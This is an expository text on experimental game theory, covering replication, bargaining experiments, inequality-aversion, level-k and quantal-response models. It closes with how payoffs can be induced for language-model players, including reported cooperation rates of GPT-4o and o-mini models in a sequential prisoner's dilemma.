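Harrison's argument makes auction theory more accurate but less precise. Suppose the theory predicts only that people will choose bids that bring their expected earnings within 5 cents of the maximum. A bidder who values the item at $8 could then bid anything from about $5.45 to $6.50, and one who values it at $4 could bid anything from $1.30 to $3.90. Most people might satisfy this prediction, but it would be little use for estimating the seller's revenue. Samuelson concludes that, on Harrison's measure, the auction results show that the theory is not precise enough to describe behaviour usefully, but no longer show that it is inaccurate.

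A theory can also pass a test even if its author knows nothing about the subject. Suppose a theorist announces the probability that a coin will land heads, and we accept the theory if the coin lands on the side the theorist gave the higher probability. A theorist who knows the true probability will pass at least half the time, but so will one who knows nothing and picks the favoured side at random. Alvaro Sandroni proved a general version of this result, which Samuelson presents. If a test almost always accepts the truth, someone who knows the test in advance can construct a theory that passes it just as often without knowing anything about the subject. Passing a fixed test is therefore weak evidence for a theory. The evidence is stronger if the theory is stated clearly enough for other people to invent new tests, and it passes those as well.

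Comparing different games is one way to create new tests. It also allows a theory to be right about how behaviour will change even if it is wrong about the exact numbers. Risk aversion, a dislike of uncertain outcomes, became a popular explanation for high bids in first-price auctions, because a higher bid trades some profit for a better chance of winning. If a bidder's utility is profit raised to a power *r* between 0 and 1, the equilibrium bid with four bidders is

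*b* = 3*v*/(3 + *r*)

When *r* is 1, the bidder cares only about average earnings and bids three quarters of value. When *r* is about 0.69, the bid is 81.25% of value. But Smith notes that someone who doesn't mind risk could make exactly the same bids if they underestimated, in a particular way, their chance of winning, so no amount of data on such bids could distinguish this from risk aversion.

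Kagel and Levin (1993) therefore compared three kinds of auction. The highest bidder always won, but paid the highest bid in one, the second-highest in another and the third-highest in the last. Risk aversion should raise bids in the first-price auction and make no difference in the second-price auction, where the best plan is to bid exactly what the object is worth to you. In the third-price auction, people should bid more than the object is worth to them, because the price will usually be well below their own bid. But they risk paying more than it is worth, so risk-averse people should bid less than others.

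In groups of ten, people in the third-price auction mostly bid more than the equilibrium for people who don't mind risk, whereas risk aversion predicts that they would bid less. Something else was pushing bids up, and it could have been doing so in first-price auctions too. But Niederle describes how Kagel and Levin also checked how bids varied with the bidder's value, and the theory's predictions held in all three kinds of auction. She adds that the three auctions differed in too many ways to show why people bid as they do, since a change in behaviour might come from the instructions or the difficulty of the task.

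Theories sometimes get directions wrong as well. In standard models of bargaining over several rounds, people who lose more from delay get a worse deal. Samuelson reports that in one experiment behaviour did not respond as predicted to how much people lost from delay, which is especially damaging because impatience is central to those models. In other experiments, people did respond as predicted to a change in what they could get by walking away. A correct direction is easier to get by luck than a correct number, because a guess between up and down is right half the time. A correct direction becomes convincing when the theory predicts a pattern that nobody would otherwise expect, such as risk aversion raising bids in one auction and lowering them in another.

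### Repeating an experiment and choosing the game

The simplest way to check a result is to run the experiment again. In a 2016 project, Colin Camerer and his co-authors repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics and found the original effect in 11 of them, a replication rate of 61%. A separate project in psychology found a rate of 36%. The comparison between the two fields is imprecise because, with only 18 experiments, the success rate for comparable economics experiments could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

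John Protzko and his colleagues later reported much better results, with 86% of attempts succeeding when four laboratories repeated 16 new findings using large samples and plans registered in advance. The journal's editors retracted the paper, partly because the authors had not registered in advance some of the measures and analyses behind its main claim.

Experimental economists seem to check each other's work fairly often. Niederle cites a study of the 70 empirical papers that the *American Economic Review* published in 2010. By 2016, researchers had published attempts to replicate just over half of the behavioural and experimental papers, compared with 33% in development economics and 12% in macroeconomics and international economics. These figures count all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Many of the attempts are a by-product of new research, since an experimenter who wants to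 study a variation usually runs the original version again for comparison.

An experiment can replicate and still mislead if the researcher chose an unusual game. Niederle calls this problem "g-hacking". A researcher tries several games and reports one that produces the desired result as if it were typical. The result may not appear in similar games.

Positive results become less reliable when researchers try an idea in several games and report only the first success. Suppose they test 200 ideas, half of them true, and each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a positive result when there is no effect. If they test each idea once, they get 80 correct positive results and 5 false ones, so 94% of the positive results are correct. If they instead try each idea in up to ten games, stopping at the first success, nearly all 100 true ideas succeed, but so do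 about 40 of the false ones, because the chance of at least one false positive in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Only 71% of the reported successes are then correct. This calculation assumes that the ten tries are independent, which is not quite true in practice.

Researchers can mislead in this way without meaning to. In games like matching pennies, where equilibrium requires players to choose at random, some experimenters found behaviour close to equilibrium and others did not. Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and Robert Slonim drew ten such games at random and found that people came closest to equilibrium when it required them to use the two actions about equally often. So a supporter and a critic of the theory could each have picked games that seemed to prove them right, while reporting their data honestly.

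The same problem affects Allais's choices between gambles. Experimenters have repeated them many times, which made the pattern look general, but more than 40% of these experiments used Allais's own probabilities and prizes or nearly identical ones. When Christina McGranaghan and her colleagues tried a wide range of other values, they often found a weaker effect, and sometimes the opposite one. Expected utility theory still fails for Allais's original gambles, but those gambles are a poor guide to how often it fails.

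Niederle does not object to carefully chosen examples if the researcher says how they were chosen. One striking case is enough to show that a theory can fail. But anyone who claims that one theory generally predicts better than another should draw the games at random or cover the whole range of payoffs. Registering a plan in advance helps less, because a researcher can write the plan after privately trying several games.

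### Outside the laboratory

In 2007 the economists Steven Levitt and John List argued that laboratory behaviour, especially generosity, may be a poor guide to what people do elsewhere. Participants know that a researcher is watching and usually play for small amounts, and those who volunteer may differ from people who trade or bargain for a living.

Experimenters have tested several of these doubts. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick hid bargainers' choices even from the experimenter, and people made only slightly more unfair offers. Researchers have tested the effect of stakes in poorer countries, where they can afford to offer several months' salary. Guillaume Fréchette reviewed experiments that compared students with professionals and found that in many of them, studying only the students would have led to qualitatively similar conclusions. The exceptions included nurses, who seem more altruistic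 than the average student. These findings answer the general suspicion that nothing in a laboratory is real, but they do not show that any particular number, such as the share of people who cooperate, will be the same elsewhere.

Niederle replies that evidence from outside the laboratory is also hard to apply elsewhere, because it comes from a particular place with its own customs. Her rule of thumb is to use field studies to measure the size of an effect in a given population, and laboratory experiments to identify the mechanism behind it. The two can also support each other. In one study, she and her colleagues used a laboratory-style task to measure how competitive Dutch ninth-graders were. The measure helped predict which school subjects the students chose, even after allowing for grades, confidence and attitudes to risk, and it accounted for about 20% of the difference between boys'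 and girls' choices.

Theory can also help us decide where a result should hold. Smith's markets came close to the competitive price with surprisingly few traders. Samuelson describes later models in which budget limits and a steady flow of public offers push a market towards efficient trades almost mechanically. If these models are right, similar results should appear in other markets with those features, even if the traders are not especially clever. Smith's results would then be good evidence about the trading rules but weak evidence that traders reason as the theory assumes.

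Economists have used tested theory to design real institutions. Before the US Federal Communications Commission first auctioned radio spectrum, it commissioned experiments, led by Charles Plott, to check that the proposed procedure would work. Matching new doctors to hospitals shows more clearly how theory, field evidence and experiments fit together.

Hospitals competing for new doctors tend to make offers earlier and earlier, and to demand an answer before candidates have heard from hospitals they might prefer. A central clearinghouse can prevent this by collecting everyone's rankings and assigning all the places at once. According to the theory, the assignment should be stable, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than the partners they were given. Suppose two doctors, Ann and Ben, both prefer City Hospital to County Hospital, and both hospitals prefer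 Ann. Sending Ben to City and Ann to County is unstable, because Ann and City would both gain by making their own arrangement. Doctors and hospitals that expect such assignments have a reason to avoid the clearinghouse.

Roth compared regions of the United Kingdom and found that the clearinghouses that survived were mostly those that produced stable assignments. But there were exceptions, and the regions differed in other ways. One British doctor thought the data simply showed that doctors in Scotland and Wales liked central systems. John Kagel and Roth then created two laboratory markets that differed only in how the clearinghouse made assignments. Only the stable procedure stopped the early offers. The experiment could not show how large the effect would be among real doctors, but it removed the regional differences that had made the British evidence ambiguous.

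Even a stable clearinghouse sometimes fails, so the theory does not guarantee success. The experiment also helped persuade people. American judges had a similar problem with early offers to law clerks, but when Roth told them how medicine had dealt with it, they replied that they were very different from doctors. They found the experiment with students much more convincing, although other considerations prevailed.

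## Revising a theory that has failed

When a prediction keeps failing after experimenters have checked the payments, the instructions and the players, the theory has to change. Predictions for laboratory games usually assume that players care only about their own money, foresee what the others will do, and never choose a worse action by mistake. Economists have tried relaxing each assumption while keeping as much of the rest of the theory as possible. Much of this work began with a very simple game.

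### Turning down money

In 1977 the organisers of a workshop gave the German economist Werner Güth 1,000 marks to run experiments. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, recall that people in earlier experiments usually bargained face to face, so attraction or prior acquaintance could affect the result. Güth wanted to avoid this and to use the simplest possible bargain. He chose the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If both players care only about money, the responder should accept any positive amount, so by backward induction the proposer should offer the smallest one possible.

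In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) had 21 pairs divide sums of 4 to 10 marks. Falk's lecture slides *Bargaining experiments* give the main figures. Proposers offered 37% on average, and seven of the 21 offered exactly half. When the players came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half, but responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

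The rejections are more damaging to the theory than the generous offers. If a responder plans to refuse anything below 40%, the proposer's best reply is to offer 40%, so any division can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* treats the ultimatum game as a failure of subgame perfection, the requirement behind backward induction that every plan must still be worth carrying out when the time comes. But a responder who actually turns down 3 marks has chosen less money over more. Cooper and Kagel (2009), in *Other Regarding Preferences*, point out that responders don't need to use backward induction or guess how anyone else will behave, so confusion about strategy can't explain the rejections.

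Two variations of the ultimatum game suggest that proposers are generous mostly because they fear rejection. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, the most common gift is nothing, although some people still give half. In Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick's "impunity game", a responder who refuses loses only their own share, and the proposer keeps the rest. In the last five rounds of that game, every proposer made the selfish equilibrium offer.

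Experimenters then tried other explanations for the rejections:

- **Stakes.** Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth raised the sum 25-fold in Slovakia. Responders rejected 14% of offers below half, compared with 26% at the lowest stakes, but the average offer fell only from 45% to 43%. In Indonesia, Lisa Cameron used sums worth about three months' income to the players and found no significant change in offers.
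- **Culture.** Roth and his colleagues ran the game in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo. By the tenth round, the most common offer was still half in the American and Slovenian cities but only 40% in Jerusalem. Responders in Jerusalem were also the most willing to accept any given low offer, so proposers there seem to have judged their partners correctly. A later project in small-scale societies found average offers from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% in Lamalera, Indonesia.
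- **Experience.** In ten-round experiments, early offers vary widely and later ones gather between 40% and 50%. Practice makes offers more alike without bringing them near zero.
- **Anonymity.** The slight drop in offers that Bolton and Zwick found when they hid choices from the experimenter appeared only in the first five rounds. In the last five, offers were slightly higher.

Higher stakes and local customs matter, but neither brings most groups close to the selfish prediction. The Machiguenga perhaps come closest, since they rejected only one of 21 offers. But their proposers still typically offered 15% or 25%, far more than the minimum.

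### A defence from longer bargains

In *Testing non-cooperative bargaining theory*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1985) defended the standard theory. They thought the ultimatum game was a poor test because it gives one side all the bargaining power, so they added a second round. The first player offers a division of 100 pence. If the second player refuses, only 25 pence remain, and the second player makes the final offer. A selfish second player can get nearly all of the 25 pence by refusing, so the first player should offer about 25 pence.

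When people first played, the most common offer was 50, and responders rejected 15% of offers. The experimenters then asked the responders to play again as first players, and their most common offer was 25, as predicted. Playing second seemed to have taught people to reason backwards.

The evidence was weaker than it looked. The instructions told people they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings, which is close to telling them to behave as the theory assumes. The second game also had no real responders, though the players did not know this, so nobody could reject an offer of 25. Finally, the predicted offer of 25% is less unequal than an offer of almost nothing, so people may have found it acceptable for reasons unrelated to backward induction.

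Güth and Reinhard Tietz tested this last possibility by making the equilibrium much more unequal. In one version the money shrank to a tenth after a refusal, so the first player should have offered about 10%. In the other it shrank only to nine tenths, so the offer should have been about 90%. Average offers were 24% and 30%, and rose to 33% and 41% after the players had changed roles and partners. In the first version, then, practice moved people away from the prediction. Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel, in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, reproduced the favourable two-round result but found that the theory did badly in longer games.

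The most systematic test varied how much each player lost from delay. In *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, Ochs and Roth (1989) had pairs divide $30 and gave each player a separate discount factor, the fraction of its value that money keeps in the second round. In theory, only the second player's factor should affect the opening offer. If that factor is 40%, refusing the offer is worth at most 40% of $30, or $12, to the second player. The first player's factor doesn't matter, because a selfish first player would accept almost nothing in the final round.

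| First player's discount factor | Second player's discount factor | Predicted opening offer | Observed offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | $12 | Moved towards $12 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | $12 | Close to $15 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | $18 | Usually below $15 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | $18 | Slightly lower still |

An experimenter who tried only the combination in the first row would have reported that the theory succeeded. Across all four combinations, offers did not follow the second player's discount factor, and the first player usually kept the larger share even when the theory predicted that the second player would get it.

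Second players also behaved like the ultimatum responders. They rejected 16% of opening offers, and in 81% of those cases they then asked for less money than they had just refused. For example, a player whose money keeps 40% of its value after a rejection can't gain financially by turning down $13, because refusing can bring at most $12. Ochs and Roth found the same pattern when they reanalysed earlier data, including those of Binmore and colleagues, and concluded that money did not measure what the bargainers wanted.

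### A dislike of inequality

Nobody can test the idea that people care about fairness until someone specifies what they count as fair and how much they will pay for it. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), did this with one formula. If a player receives *x* and the other player receives *y*, the player's utility is

*U* = *x* − *a* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *b* × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

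Here max(*y* − *x*, 0) is the amount by which the player is behind, or zero if the player is not behind. The number *a* measures the dislike of being behind, and *b* the dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than *a*. A selfish player has *a* = *b* = 0. With more than two players, each player is compared with every other player and the results are averaged. The revision changes only the payoffs, so the players still choose rationally and the solution is still an equilibrium.

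To apply the formula to the ultimatum game, let the sum be 1 and suppose the responder's share *s* is below one half. Accepting leaves the responder behind by (1 − *s*) − *s* = 1 − 2*s*, while rejecting gives both players 0 and therefore a utility of 0. The responder accepts if

*s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0

*s*(1 + 2*a*) ≥ *a*

*s* ≥ *a*/(1 + 2*a*)

With *a* = 0.5, the smallest acceptable share is 0.5/2, or one quarter. The threshold stays below one half however large *a* is, so responders always accept an equal split.

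Fehr and Schmidt chose a spread of values to match what responders had done in earlier experiments. The values determine the best offer for a selfish proposer who doesn't know the responder's type:

| Share of responders | *a* | Smallest acceptable share | Chance that someone accepts this offer | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1/4 | 60% | 45% |
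| 30% | 1 | 1/3 | 90% | 60% |
| 10% | 4 | 4/9 | 100% | 56% |

Even a completely selfish proposer should offer a third. Proposers with *b* above one half offer an equal split, because giving up one unit narrows the gap by two, and they value that reduction at more than one unit.

The same preferences lead to a very different outcome when proposers compete. In a game Roth and his colleagues ran in the four cities, nine people made offers to one responder, who could accept only the highest. Offers rose until the responder received almost everything. In Fehr and Schmidt's model this is the only equilibrium outcome for any values of *a* and *b*. Even a proposer who hates inequality does better by offering slightly more than the others, because if one proposer holds back, someone else will win and the result will still be unequal.

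Fehr and Schmidt also applied their assumed values to contributions to a common fund. Cooperation in a typical group of four requires everyone to have a large *b*, which should happen in only 2.6% of groups. In the experiments, 73% of people contributed nothing in the final round. If players can pay to punish those who don't contribute, one or two people with strong feelings can make everyone else contribute. The model then allows full cooperation in 61% of groups, and in the one available experiment about 80% of people cooperated fully. These comparisons were rough, and Fehr and Schmidt knew the results beforehand, but they had taken their values from a different game.

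In the dictator game, the formula predicts that people give either nothing or half. In one experiment, 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggested letting the dislike of being ahead grow more than proportionally with the gap, which would remove the problem but complicate the model.

### An unequal outcome that people accept

In *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, Prasnikar and Roth (1992) looked for games in which explanations of the bargaining results made different predictions. In their best-shot game, two players choose, one after the other, how many units of a public good to provide. Both benefit only from the larger of the two numbers, and each pays 82 cents for every unit they provide. The first unit is worth $1.00 to each player, the second 95 cents, the third 90, the fourth 85 and the fifth 80.

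If the first player provides nothing, a selfish second player should provide four units, since each of the first four is worth more to that player than it costs. The good is then worth $3.70 to each player. The first player keeps all $3.70, while the second pays $3.28 and keeps 42 cents. The second player could instead provide nothing, leaving both with nothing.

The second player's 42 cents is about 10% of the total earnings, and ultimatum responders usually reject such a small share. Yet play in the best-shot game moved towards the selfish equilibrium. Prasnikar and Roth's players knew each other's payoffs, unlike the players in an earlier experiment with the same result, who might therefore not have realised how unequal the outcome was.

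This is awkward for Fehr and Schmidt's formula. A second player who provides four units ends up $3.28 behind, with a utility of 0.42 − 3.28*a*, which is negative if *a* is above 0.13. Providing one unit gives 0.18 − 0.82*a*, which is negative if *a* is above 0.22, and providing two or three units doesn't help such a player either. In the assumed population, 70% of people have an *a* of at least 0.5, so most second players should have provided nothing.

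Samuelson notes that in the best-shot game, the unequal outcome is at least as good for both players as any equal one, so perhaps people object to inequality only when it isn't needed to make everyone better off. This is plausible, but he warns that a notion of fairness that changes with each new game becomes hard to use. Falk offers intentions as an explanation. The first player can't propose an even division, so providing nothing may seem less insulting than a stingy offer.

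There is good separate evidence that intentions matter. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher had proposers choose between one alternative and an 8–2 split, which gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2. Responders rejected the 8–2 split most often when the alternative was 5–5. When the proposer had no alternative, 18% still rejected it. The split gave both players the same amounts each time, so a theory based only on outcomes predicts the same rejection rate. Those 18% of rejections suggest that inequality itself bothers some people, but other choices suggest otherwise. In one study, Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin let 36 people either take 200 while someone else got 800 or leave both with nothing, and all 36 took the 200.

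### Reasoning only a few steps ahead

Suppose everyone in a group names a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If nobody guesses above 67, no guess above 44 makes sense either, and the argument continues down to 0. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. Players have little reason to consider fairness in this game, because there is one fixed prize and one winner.

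In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the guessing game with groups of 15 to 18 people. In the first round the average guess was 36.7 and nobody guessed 0. Anyone who had would have lost, because the winner was whoever came closest to two thirds of the average, which was 24.5. Guesses clustered around 33 and 22. These clusters are hard to explain by repeatedly ruling out guesses that are too high, which gives cutoffs of 67, 44 and 30. They are easier to explain if players reasoned about what others would guess. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If the others have worked that out, the best guess is 22, then 15, and so on.

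Level-k models turn this into a theory. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, for example at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the guessing game with a multiplier *m*, a level-*k* player guesses

50 × *m*ᵏ

Every player above level 0 does the best they can, given what they expect the others to do. But they wrongly assume that all the others reason exactly one step less than they do.

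Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong changed that last assumption in 2004. In their cognitive hierarchy model, a player at level *k* expects a mixture of all the lower levels, in the right proportions. The share of people at each level follows a Poisson distribution,

*f*(*k*) = *e*^(−τ) × τᵏ / *k*!

where τ is the average number of steps and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers up to *k* (with 0! = 1). They found that a τ of about 1.5 fitted data from many games. This puts 22% of people at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and the rest higher.

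With τ = 1.5 and a multiplier of two thirds, level 1 guesses 33.3. Level 2 expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Their average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so level 2 guesses 26.7. Level 3 guesses 23.9 by the same method. Averaging over all levels gives a prediction for the whole group. Nagel also used a multiplier of one half, which allows a second comparison with the same τ:

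| Multiplier | Equilibrium | Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | Nagel's first-round average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 0 | 33.5 | 36.7 |
| One half | 0 | 26.7 | 27.1 |

The cognitive hierarchy model does much better than equilibrium here at predicting both how high the guesses are and how far they fall when the multiplier changes. It is less good at predicting individual guesses. With these numbers, none of its levels guesses exactly 22.2, whereas level 2 in the simpler model does.

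The number of steps also depends on who is playing. When the economist Richard Thaler ran the two-thirds game in the *Financial Times* in 1997, the average entry was 18.9, which would require a much higher τ. Newspaper readers had more time to think and chose whether to enter. Researchers now estimate levels for language models, and there is no reason to assume that a τ of 1.5 will fit them.

Both versions describe first attempts better than later ones. Nagel's players learned the results, and their guesses fell over the next three rounds. To account for this, she took the previous round's average as the new starting point instead of 50. This makes sense for a repeated guessing game, but it adds an assumption about what level 0 does.

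That assumption is harder to justify in other games. In the guessing game, 50 is a natural starting point, but it's often unclear what an unthinking player would do in a negotiation or an auction. A researcher who may decide how level 0 behaves after seeing the data can make the higher levels fit many different results. A person's level also doesn't seem to be a stable trait. Sotiris Georganas, P.J. Healy and Roberto Weber estimated the same people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between their levels in one and their levels in the other.

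### Letting choices be noisy

People sometimes press the wrong button, miscalculate or choose differently for no obvious reason. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built such noise into equilibrium. In the logit form of their quantal response equilibrium, a player chooses action *j* with probability

*P*(*j*) = *e*^(λ*u*ⱼ) / (*e*^(λ*u*₁) + *e*^(λ*u*₂) + … + *e*^(λ*u*ₙ))

where *u*ⱼ is the expected payoff from action *j* and λ measures how strongly payoffs affect choices. If λ is 0, every action is equally likely. As λ grows, players choose the best action more and more reliably, and behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. In between, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which builds the cost of a deviation into the theory itself.

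This is still an equilibrium because each player correctly accounts for the others' mistakes when calculating expected payoffs. A small chance of a later mistake can therefore change a player's best choice now.

In McKelvey and Palfrey's centipede game, two players take turns. The player whose turn it is can take the larger part of the money on the table, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles the total and gives the other player the next move. In the four-move version, if both pass throughout, the first player gets $6.40 and the second $1.60. The second player would do better by taking $3.20 at the last move. Knowing this, the first player should take at the third move, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move. Backward induction therefore predicts that the first player takes 40 cents immediately.

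In their 1992 experiment, only 7% of 281 games ended that way. The table shows the payoffs from taking at each move and how often players who reached that move took the money. The last column shows the logit form applied to each move, with λ = 1.7 per dollar, roughly the value that fits these data best.

| Move | Who moves | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | Observed taking | Logit prediction |
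|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | $0.40 | $0.10 | 7% | 25% |
| 2 | Second player | $0.20 | $0.80 | 38% | 32% |
| 3 | First player | $1.60 | $0.40 | 65% | 68% |
| 4 | Second player | $0.80 | $3.20 | 75% | 94% |

The predictions are calculated backward from the last move, where taking is worth $1.60 more than passing, so the second player takes with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−1.7 × 1.6)), or 94%. At the third move, passing brings the first player 0.94 × $0.80 + 0.06 × $6.40, or about $1.15 on average, while taking brings $1.60. The difference is only 45 cents, so the first player takes 68% of the time. One move earlier, the chance that the first player will pass makes passing the better choice for the second player.

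So a little noise at the end leads to a lot of passing at the start. With one parameter, the model reproduces the rise in taking from the second move to the third, but it predicts too much taking at the first and last moves.

McKelvey and Palfrey's original explanation was that about 5% of people are altruists who always pass. Selfish players then have a reason to imitate them. At the third move, passing earns the first player more on average than taking if the second player has more than a one-in-seven chance of passing too. In the experiment, a quarter of second players who reached the last move passed, so a first player would have earned an average of about $2.20 by passing and $1.60 by taking.

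Noise explains some other results more simply. Suppose one player in matching pennies gets a larger prize for matching on heads. In a Nash equilibrium, the larger prize doesn't change how often this player chooses heads, because that frequency depends only on keeping the opponent indifferent. Instead, the opponent chooses heads less often. Jack Ochs found in 1995 that players did choose the action with the larger prize more often, as common sense suggests and the logit form predicts.

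### Telling a repair from an excuse

A theorist can always account for a theory's latest failure by adding something to the theory. A good revision should also keep the old theory's successes and predict behaviour in games that weren't used to design it. Some possible result must also count against it.

Models of inequality aversion still predict the outcome of competitive markets, which was the main success of the selfish theory. The logit form keeps the predictions of Nash equilibrium where large differences in payoff make mistakes rare. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models keep the standard prediction when one action is best whatever others do, since everyone above level 0 chooses that action. Equilibria that people reach by learning are harder to explain with these models, unless the starting point moves as it does in Nagel's account.

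The economist Avner Shaked, one of the three who had defended the selfish theory in 1985, made the most sweeping criticism of Fehr and Schmidt. Their model lets *a* and *b* vary from person to person, so a theorist can get predictions ranging from fierce competition to full cooperation by choosing the mix of values. Shaked argued that such a theory explains nothing. Cooper and Kagel think this standard is too strict, because no single formula will fit everyone's preferences exactly.

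Shaked is right that the ultimatum data can't be strong evidence for the model, since Fehr and Schmidt chose the values of *a* to match them. But some predictions hold for every allowed value, and experimenters have tested several. John Kagel and Katherine Wolfe had one person divide $15 among three people and then picked one of the other two at random to accept or reject. If that person rejected, both the proposer and the responder got nothing, but the third person received a consolation prize. Suppose the proposer keeps $12, offers the responder $2 and gives the third person $1. With a consolation prize of $12,

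accepting gives 2 − 5*a* − 0.5*b*

rejecting gives −6*a*

Accepting is better by 2 + *a* − 0.5*b*, which is positive for any *a* and *b* that the model allows. So hardly anyone should have rejected an offer when the prize was $12. But responders rejected 20% of offers, almost the same as the 21% they rejected when there was no prize. They seem to have been punishing the proposer without much regard for the third person.

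Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel asked people to choose among three divisions, as the middle person in each:

| Division | Richest person | Chooser | Poorest person | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 | 5 | 70% |
| B | 13 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| C | 10 | 8 | 1 | 3% |

The chooser gets 8 in every case, so only the comparison with others should matter. Compared with A, C reduces the gap with the richest person by 6 and increases the gap with the poorest by 4. Because *a* is at least as large as *b*, anyone who dislikes inequality in Fehr and Schmidt's sense should choose C. Most people chose A, which has the largest total and leaves the poorest person best off.

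Inequality aversion also makes a prediction about the centipede game that no choice of parameter values can change. A second player who passes at the last move gives up money and goes from being ahead to being behind, so every type the theory allows should take. The same reasoning applies at each earlier move, so the theory predicts that the first player will take at once, the same prediction that selfishness gives. People do pass in this game, and a dislike of unequal outcomes, as the formula defines it, can't explain why.

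These failures answer Shaked's charge by showing that the model can be wrong, but they don't make it useless. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann ran a test that Fehr and Schmidt had proposed, using people's choices in some games to predict the same people's choices in others. The model predicted the group's behaviour fairly well but individuals' behaviour poorly. Samuelson argues that we should expect exceptions to any simple theory, and that this one is valuable because its predictions are clear enough to check in new settings.

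The logit form appears to have much less freedom because it fits only one number, λ, but it can predict behavior in a new game only if λ stays the same from one game to the next. McKelvey and Palfrey also ran a six-move centipede game, in which the money kept doubling. The λ of 1.7 from the four-move game predicts that 24% of first players take immediately and 31% of second players take at the next move. The observed rates were 1% and 6%. They also ran the four-move game with payoffs four times as large. The same λ predicts that 67% of first players take at the first move, but only 15% did. A λ a little under 0.5 would fit this high-stakes game much better, but a value chosen after seeing the results doesn't predict them.

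The logit formula also assumes a particular distribution of errors, and a researcher could have chosen another. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved in 2008 that if a researcher may choose any distribution, quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in a single game. The logit form rules out much more, because it always gives the better of two actions more than half of the choices. It therefore predicts that selfish players will accept more than half of the offers of any given positive size. Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser found that responders rejected 60% of offers of a fifth or less. When responders could also send the proposer a message, they rejected only 32%, and most of those who received low offers wrote something angry. Logit noise around selfish preferences can't explain the 60% rate or why it fell when responders could send messages.

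Cognitive hierarchy models predict behaviour in a new game best when it resembles the game they were based on. Changing the target in the guessing game from two thirds of the average to one half is a small change, and a τ of 1.5 still works. The models have been less successful at predicting the behaviour of different people, or of the same people in an unrelated game.

A realistic theory may need more than one of these changes, since people can dislike an unfair offer, stop reasoning after two steps and also make mistakes. Fehr and Schmidt thought that adding random choice might explain much of the behaviour their model missed in the common-fund games. But each addition brings another number to estimate, and a combined model will almost always fit existing data better than its parts do. The fairest comparison is to estimate all the numbers on one set of games, then see which model best predicts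 behaviour in another set without changing them.

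## Setting the payoffs of AI players

So far the players have been people, and the experimenter could pay them. A language model has no use for money, so when an experimenter gives it a payoff table, it isn't obvious whether or how the numbers influence its choices.

### Substitutes for money

Most experimenters state the payoffs in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. For example, they may tell the model that it earns 3 points if both players choose blue, and ask it to earn as many points as possible, though nothing happens to the model if it earns more.

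An experimenter can instead use the payoffs as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the model becomes more likely to make choices with high payoffs. This training slightly changes the player, whereas a person who earns $10 in an experiment usually leaves the laboratory with the same preferences.

The remaining possibility is to induce nothing and measure the preferences that a model already has from earlier training, meaning any stable pattern in its choices. These correspond to a human player's home-grown preferences. Smith's conditions for inducing a value show what each method lacks:

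| Condition | Payoffs in the prompt | Payoffs as training reward | Existing preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsatiation: more is better | Holds if the model follows the instruction to earn more | Holds if training reinforces higher payoffs more strongly | The experimenter has to find out |
| Saliency: reward depends on choices, in a way the player understands | The model can read the rule but receives no reward | Choices determine the reward, but the model may learn the wrong rule | Fails, as there is no reward |
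| Dominance: reward outweighs other motives | Often fails | Can hold after enough training | Fails, as only the other motives are present |

With any of these methods, the experimenter can easily meet the privacy condition, that players know only their own payoffs, by leaving the other player's payoffs out of the prompt.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, show how dominance can fail. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's choice. If the first player cooperates, the second always earns more by defecting. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, people in that position cooperated 31% of the time. GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time when a point was supposedly worth 50 cents and 97% when it was supposedly worth $5,000. Even when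 instructed to be purely self-interested, it cooperated almost every time.

Under the same standard prompts, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini cooperated at this point only about 1% of the time. These are small reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. So even when stated payoffs seem to control a model's choices, that control depends on the model's earlier training, which the experimenter did not choose.

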